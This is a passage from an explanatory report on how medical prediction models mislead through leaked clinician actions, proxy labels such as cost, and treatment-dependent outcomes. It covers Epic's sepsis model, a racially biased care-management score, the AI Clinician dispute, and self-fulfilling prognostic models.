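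A model must beat this baseline, but that isn't enough, because full records also contain doctors' notes and more detailed traces of their decisions. A stricter test would score the model only on patients for whom clinicians had not yet acted. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did something similar when they followed emergency patients whom physicians had not tested for a heart attack. In the example, developers would check whether the model can identify the four patients who died among the 900 without a test order.

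## Evaluations of systems in use: sepsis alerts and cost-based risk scores

Hospitals sometimes adopt a model before anyone outside the company that made it has checked it for leakage or a misleading label. Outside researchers later tested two such systems that affected very large numbers of American patients. Epic's sepsis model was supposed to warn staff early, but much of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made after they had begun to act. A score used to select patients for extra care predicted their medical costs well, but cost understated how sick Black patients were.

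### How Epic built its sepsis model

Epic's medical-record software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). In 2018 the company released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Patients with sepsis are less likely to die if they receive antibiotics and fluids early, so a reliable warning before staff noticed the condition could save lives.

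The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Each hospital chooses the threshold, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotics. The use of antibiotics can indicate that clinicians already suspect an infection.

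The label also depended on clinicians, because Epic took sepsis cases from hospital billing codes and set the onset at the time the clinician intervened, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Andrew Wong, a University of Michigan researcher, told the outlet that the model had in effect learned "which patients will be billed for sepsis" instead of which patients meet the clinical criteria.

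The definition of onset can also make a late prediction count as an early one. Suppose a patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis at noon and a doctor starts treatment at 3 p.m. A high score at 2 p.m. comes an hour before onset by Epic's definition, but two hours after onset by the clinical criteria.

Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organizations. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

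### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

In 2021, Wong and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital, using a definition of sepsis based largely on clinical criteria. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so 88% of the alerts were false. The model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 stays, leaving 183 in which an alert might have led to earlier treatment.

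Wong and his colleagues pointed out that these 183 patients were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Epic replied, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both descriptions are fair, but staff would have had to deal with about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, told MedCity News that the system issued sepsis alerts two or three times a day for a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate.

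Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could not have raised the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Different definitions of sepsis probably explain part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argues that billing codes alone are too imprecise to define sepsis in a way that matters to patients.

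Michigan's result was not unusual. The meta-analysis combined three studies of the original model, one of them covering nine hospitals, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that random alerts would have had a similar specificity to the model's in the emergency departments of two county hospitals.

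Epic's director of nursing defended the model in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News), citing experience at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system where emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. This result is compatible with a low AUROC, because an alert can speed up treatment by reminding staff to act on what they already suspect.

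### Counting only predictions made before clinicians acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model's predictions added anything to what clinicians already knew. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they compared the time of each prediction with the time of clinicians' first response. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They inferred that clinicians suspected sepsis from orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the clinical criteria.

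The team calculated how well each patient's highest score up to a given point separated patients with sepsis from those without it.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, when a prediction is useless. The bottom row covers the period when a warning would help most. In that period, the model's positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so it did no better than picking patients at random.

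Counting only scores from before a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Clinicians usually order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan release that some of the model's data probably reflect clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

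Another possible explanation for the drop is that any model has less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when clinicians first responded, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

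Much of the decline may therefore come from having to predict earlier, and only the remaining 0.06 points from reliance on clinicians' actions. Whatever the cause, Epic's model did not identify these patients before their clinicians responded. The comparison also shows that removing clinicians' orders from the inputs would not have been enough, because the simple model used no orders and was still barely better than chance.

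### The revised model

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees and let hospitals adjust the model using data from their own past patients. It also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and new organ damage. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

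The largest independent test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The team repeated Kamran and colleagues' check by moving the cutoff to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
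|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The AUROC barely fell, so the new version does not seem to depend on clinicians' orders the way the old one did. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians responded, depending on the health system. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before the sepsis criteria were met. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study's results were consistent with the developer's figures. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the local tuning together, so the study cannot show which change helped most.

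The new version can miss sepsis at the start of a visit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model once per patient or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. They then evaluated the model hour by hour, checking whether patients with high recent scores developed sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62,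 with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Part of the reason is probably who remains in the hospital. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, and many were easy to recognize as low-risk. When each patient counts once, ranking these patients below someone who develops sepsis on the second day raises the model's AUROC. An hourly comparison on the second day excludes them because they have gone home. In the four-system study, scoring individual predictions lowered the AUROC less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but the models were tuned locally and the study did not calculate a separate AUROC for each hour.

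The Sepsis-3 label still depends on clinicians. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis that nobody recognized or treated, the label was "no sepsis," and a correct alert counted as a false alarm. The study can therefore show that the model flagged cases before clinicians recognized them, but not that it finds cases clinicians miss.

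Clinicians at all four health systems saw the new version's alerts, which might also have prompted the culture and antibiotics that the label requires, making the alerts appear correct. It is somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The Boston study is more reassuring because its AUROC of 0.86 came from a period when the model ran without showing its scores to staff.

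Even a perfect prediction of Sepsis-3 might come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may act sooner when reading a case than they would on a busy ward, because they know that something important is coming.

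When the meta-analysis appeared, Epic pointed out in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the included studies covered first-generation models. That is a reasonable defense of the current product, but it does not help patients at hospitals that still run the older models.

### A care-management score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programs that give extra attention to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so health systems buy software to identify patients who would benefit most. One widely used product ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care over the following year.

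Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined this score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so comparing predicted with actual cost would have revealed few problems.

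The bias appeared when the researchers compared the health of patients with the same score. At the score above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

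Cost understates Black patients' needs because the health system spends about $1,800 less per year on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients may find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and doctors may treat them differently or earn less of their trust. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the resulting gap.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically considered for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

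The researchers then trained models with the same data and method but different labels. Among patients above the program's cutoff, 14.1% were Black when the model was trained to predict cost, compared with 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

The software's developer confirmed the problem on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it shows that the new score ranked patients more fairly, but not whether anyone's health improved.

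### Why a proxy label can mislead

Cost in this case is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It can be written as

proxy = target + error.

With enough data, a model trained on the proxy predicts the average target plus the proxy's average error for similar patients. If the average error is the same for everyone, it shifts all predictions equally and doesn't change how patients are ranked. But if it varies with the inputs, the model learns it along with the target. The careless and biased graders of retinal photographs differ in the same way.

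Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat fully. Patients in group A receive all the treatment they need, while patients in group B receive three-quarters of what they need.

| Chronic conditions | Cost of full treatment | Actual cost, group A | Actual cost, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
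| 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

If a program enrolls everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, patients in group A qualify with three conditions, but patients in group B need four. A model that predicted every cost in the table perfectly would still produce this result, so more data or a better algorithm would not help.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove for linear regression that if the error in a proxy label is related to the inputs, the errors in the predictions will be too. In one of their examples, a model predicts diabetes from survey data, and the label is whether a doctor has diagnosed the disease. Uninsured people probably need worse symptoms before they receive a diagnosis, so the model underestimates their risk. The researchers propose modeling this difference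 explicitly, which requires outside knowledge of how often diabetes goes undiagnosed in each group, because it can't be estimated from the survey alone.

### When extra inputs make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model every available input can make it worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they assume the model will ignore useless inputs.

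In the example, suppose the groups are equally large and the model's only input is the number of conditions each patient has. It predicts the average cost, $5,250 for three conditions and $7,000 for four, so it ranks patients correctly by need. If the developers add last year's spending, which reveals who receives less care, the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting actual cost for patients with three conditions falls from $750 to zero. But the error in predicting the cost of their full treatment rises from $750 to about $1,060, and patients in group B drop in the ranking.

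The theorem compares a model that uses inputs X with one that also uses an extra input Z, where both predict the average proxy as well as their inputs allow. The larger model is at least as inaccurate about the true target if

Cov(larger model's prediction, target | X) ≤ 0.

In words, among patients with the same original inputs, those for whom the larger model predicts higher values do not have higher target values on average. The extra input then makes predictions vary among these patients without tracking the target, which can only add error. In the example, the covariance is exactly zero because patients with the same number of conditions have the same need.

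The covariance can also be negative. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of predicting crime from arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding neighborhood to the model raises that person's predicted risk, which is correct for another arrest but wrong for another crime. But extra inputs do not make predictions worse if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise.

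The team applied the idea to a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released instead of the real records to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending. A second predicted cost from only the 128 inputs about current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Leaving out inputs can therefore reduce the harm from a bad label when no better one is available. But developers can't confirm this by checking how well each model predicts the proxy, because the larger model will usually predict it better.

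The program may also change the proxy. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) compared cost with medical need in the same case. Among patients without high need, 37% had high costs in the full population, compared with 64% of such patients in the program. They suggest that enrolled patients cost more because clinicians watch them more closely. Selection could produce the same pattern, since the program chose patients partly for their high predicted costs. If closer supervision is part of the reason, a developer who retrains the model on later costs will find enrolled patients even more expensive, which would seem to confirm that the program chose the right people.

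### Stroke codes and the patients who seek care

A diagnosis can also be a proxy for health, though it seems a closer one than a bill. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which emergency patients would soon be diagnosed with stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, which made medical sense. They also included accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and sinusitis, which did not.

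None of these is a plausible major cause of stroke, but each shows that the patient went to a doctor, who wrote something down. A stroke code also requires the patient to seek care, a doctor to order tests, and someone to record the result. All of these steps are more likely to happen for people who see doctors often, so the model partly predicts who uses health care. Suppose 20 of 1,000 frequent patients and 20 of 1,000 infrequent patients have a stroke, but doctors diagnose 18 of the frequent patients and 10 of the infrequent ones. A model trained on the codes will give the frequent patients almost twice the risk.

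This criticism also applies to the improved care-management score, because a chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, counting recorded conditions still understates their need, though probably by less than cost does. The blood test results in the 2019 study support its main finding because they don't depend on a recorded diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whom a clinician chose to test.

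If developers can obtain the true outcome for a small number of patients, they may be able to correct the proxy. In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) trains a model on plentiful proxy data, then uses a few true labels to estimate how to correct it. This works well if only a few inputs need correcting, and it then needs far fewer true labels than training a new model would. On a travel website, for example, people clicked on expensive hotels more than they booked them, but clicks were otherwise a good guide to bookings. In medical records, she found that hospitals recorded obesity at very different rates for patients with similar body mass.

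### Repeating suspicion and predicting the wrong quantity

The original Epic model and the cost score failed in different ways, so a test that detects one failure can miss the other. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 when judged against clinical criteria for sepsis over the whole stay. That label was reasonable, and the problem appeared only when Kamran and colleagues changed the time of prediction. The cost score had no timing problem, because it used one year's records to predict the next year's spending. Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare it with a different label to find its bias.

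A sepsis model that repeats clinicians' suspicions mainly wastes their time, but the cost score could change who received care. The score's errors also fell mostly on one group, and the hospital had no reason to notice them as long as the cost predictions were accurate.

The Epic model resembles the student in the weak-to-strong experiments whose input contained its supervisor's answer, but the cost-based risk score had no human opinion to copy. Its labels were accurate records of what patients' care had cost. A more capable model trained on them would only have predicted spending more precisely.

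## Treatment records: outcomes that depend on what clinicians did

The care-management score went wrong because cost is a poor measure of illness. Death is a far better measure, but a model trained on accurate death records can still go wrong, because those records show only what happened under the care each patient received.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One method learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible models for healthcare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had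 used the rule to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients because nobody could check it for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows the effect of each input as a graph. It also learned to treat asthma as protective, but a doctor could see this and correct it. Such corrections depend on someone recognizing that the pattern is wrong, and an unfamiliar pattern could be either a similar mistake or a real discovery.

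### A correct forecast that leads to a harmful decision

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with pneumonia, and 100 of them have asthma.

| | Care they receive | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all went to an ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with asthma | Intensive care | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 900 patients without asthma | Ordinary ward | 72 (8%) | 72 (8%) |

A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 8% for the others. Both predictions are correct, and they will stay correct for new patients at the same hospital as long as care doesn't change. If the hospital moves the "low-risk" asthma patients to an ordinary ward, 15 more of them die.

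Every label in this example is correct, so neither more data nor a better reference standard would help. The hospital needs the last column of the table, which its records lack. Heart attack testing left a similar gap, because patients whom physicians did not test had no result. Here every patient has an outcome, but only for the treatment they received.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnosis and prognosis. A patient's illness generally does not depend on what the physician believes, but a prognosis assumes that the patient will receive a particular standard of care. So although a biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, a death record cannot show in the same way that a treatment decision was wrong.

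### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve on clinicians' decisions. Sepsis can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them.

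The program needed three ingredients:

- **States.** The team took 48 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and summarized them in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours. Software then sorted the summaries into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments for each step.
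- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned the program +100, and a patient who died cost it 100.

The team counted how often patients moved from each state to every other state after each treatment, ignoring moves that occurred fewer than five times. The value of a treatment in a given state is then

value = average over the possible next states of (reward + 0.99 × value of the next state).

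The program chose the treatment with the highest value for each state, recalculated the values, and repeated this until its choices stopped changing. The result was a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each state. Because the reward was survival, the policy could differ from doctors' choices where those choices led to worse results.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No doctor had treated patients according to this policy, so the team had to estimate its results from patients who had received ordinary care. They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all four-hour steps, of

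probability that the policy chooses the treatment given / probability that clinicians choose it.

If a policy recommends only one treatment at each step, a patient's weight falls to zero when the clinician chose differently even once. The team therefore scored a softened version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 treatments. If that 1% is spread evenly and clinicians choose the recommended dose and one alternative equally often, a patient who received the alternative at one step still gets only 1/2,376 of the weight of a patient who received the recommended dose at that step.

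The team developed the policy on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital's intensive care units and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. On a scale from −100 to +100, the policy had an estimated median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for clinicians. Ignoring the small discount for later rewards, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

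The size of the improvement is a reason for caution, and so is the team's check of its own method. The team kept the policy fixed but estimated clinicians' behavior from 500 different groupings of the patients. The low end of the policy's estimated range was above the high end of the clinicians' range in only 66.4% of these comparisons.

### Few matches and hidden illness

A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) how such estimates can fail. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote this critique of a method they were using themselves. The team trained similar policies on data from sepsis patients in the same Boston database.

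Their test data included 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received the treatment recommended by the learned policy at every step. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Long stays almost guarantee at least one mismatch. Even if doctors agreed with a policy 70% of the time at each step, they would agree with it at all 13 steps in only about 1% of cases. Softening a policy, as the AI Clinician team did, gives the other patients some weight, but usually very little.

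A simulation built on the records avoids the shortage of matches, but its estimates can be far too optimistic. With the rewards and discount that Gottesman and colleagues used, a value of about 50 already meant that nobody died, yet their simulation gave the learned policy a value of about 70.

The recommendations were unstable too. When the team sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

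Hidden confounding, in which something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome, is harder to detect. If doctors give more drugs to patients who look worse, and the records do not capture how they look, the drugs will seem to cause deaths. Gottesman and colleagues saw a related failure when their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the program selected an option with almost no recorded failures.

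Importance sampling can make a policy of withholding treatment look safer than it is. Suppose 100 patients with mild sepsis receive no drugs and five die, while 100 with severe sepsis receive drugs and 40 die. The clinicians' death rate is 22.5%. A policy of never giving drugs matches the clinicians' decisions only for the patients with mild sepsis, so its estimated death rate is 5%, although following it could kill many of those with severe sepsis. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.

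They also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients die least often when their doses match it. A policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment produced much the same pattern. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises as actual doses diverge from almost any policy that recommends small ones. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that its policy is good.

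### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that if a policy recommended different treatment from the doctors' in difficult cases, those cases would carry almost no weight in its score, so deaths among them would barely lower it.

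They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that period may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, from which the program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour steps, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low pressure.

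Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the reproduction was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They added that one patient's record proved little about the original model. These objections are fair, but they do not answer the concerns about scoring.

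They accepted that importance sampling had compared the healthiest patients with everyone else in the no-drug result, but argued that their policy did not have this problem because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. The higher vasopressor use shows that the policy was not simply avoiding treatment. But the estimate also requires that patients whose treatment happened to match the policy were otherwise similar to the rest, and the higher use does not establish that.

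Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that they had restricted the program to treatments doctors actually used. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The restriction rules out treatments that nobody had tried, but 5% is a small share, and in the other 237 states the share was no higher. Their simulation of ordinary care predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the actual rate of 22.5%, but a simulation that reproduces the results of doctors' usual choices can still be wrong about the results of other choices.

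Their defense of the survival reward is stronger. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. Blood pressure would have been a proxy label with its own errors. They also described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing before clinical use.

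Later evidence gives little support to the AI Clinician's general preference for vasopressors over fluid. According to commentary on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, a large trial in emergency departments found no difference in deaths at 90 days between early vasopressors with restricted fluid and more fluid with later vasopressors. The trial did not test the AI Clinician's policy directly, because that policy tailored doses to each patient.

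*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on how critical care physicians respond to AI advice about treating sepsis. It used experts' ratings to define the best treatment for each case. This avoids having to guess what an untried treatment would have done, but it brings back the expert labels that the survival reward was supposed to replace.

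### When to start vasopressin

A 2025 study called OVISS applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision, when to add a second drug for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin. The study used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn a policy for adding vasopressin. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. The study projected that following the policy would lower the odds of death by 19%.

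Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the study for testing its policy on three outside datasets but doubt that the projected benefit is causal. The data did not include the timing or choice of antibiotics, or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. An unrecorded factor associated with a 46% difference in both the use of vasopressin and the risk of death could explain the entire result. Prompt, thorough care might be such a factor, since a team that starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner.

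Murray and colleagues also question the reward. The program lost 20 points if a patient died but gained one each time the norepinephrine dose was reduced. Before discounting, a patient who died after 21 reductions would count as a small success. Such intermediate rewards help a program learn from sparse outcomes, but they can also shift the target away from survival.

A randomized trial soon tested the general idea of starting vasopressin earlier. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Thirteen Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and adding it at 0.4. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned strategy.

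In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported that starting vasopressin earlier brought no benefit in what appears to be this trial, with 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) also reported that Intermountain researchers had found that giving a septic shock drug earlier did not improve survival.

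Such a trial had a reasonable chance of detecting the projected benefit. The protocol assumed that 33% of patients would otherwise die, and multiplying the odds of death by 0.81 would lower that to about 28.5%. The planners had expected 2,050 patients to be enough to detect a fall to 27.6%, and the reported trial had nearly twice as many. The result does not refute OVISS, because the trial used the same threshold for everyone, while OVISS chose the timing for each patient. Since starting earlier for everyone did not help, any advantage of the learned policy would now have to come mainly from choosing the right patients.

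### Forecasts that make themselves true

A model that only forecasts outcomes can still change treatment if doctors act on its forecasts. In the pneumonia example, if the hospital moved patients with asthma to an ordinary ward, they would die at four times the forecast rate, and routine monitoring might reveal the mistake. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can also appear to improve.

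In one hypothetical example, a cancer center wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, then offers radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, but their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

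With illustrative numbers for 100 patients of each type, suppose radiotherapy does not affect survival for those with slow-growing tumors.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumors | Survivors with fast-growing tumors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| The model decides who receives it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the model had predicted poor outcomes for them. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

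A model's AUROC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients with a high forecast risk, fewer of them will have the bad outcome, and the forecasts will look less accurate. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could explain some low scores for sepsis alerts.

Researchers worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

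| Whom doctors treat after adopting the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The model's accuracy on past records does not affect this table, so external validation does not protect against harm. In simulations, harmful models with a rising AUROC appeared under ordinary conditions, without extreme treatment effects. But real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated treatment policies to future work.

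A calibration check would flag the radiotherapy model, which forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 20% now survive. But it would also flag a helpful model, because a model that improves outcomes must make some of its own forecasts wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past data and stays calibrated after doctors start using it to decide treatment, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes.

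Regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance, but hospitals also need to track who receives treatment and what happens to those patients. Even then, a difference in outcomes before and after a model is adopted may be due to another change in care.

### Separating prognosis from the effect of treatment

An ordinary model estimates the risk of death among patients like this one, given the care that such patients usually receive. Choosing a treatment requires two other numbers, the patient's risk with the treatment and the risk without it. Guerdan and colleagues set out three assumptions under which past records can supply them:

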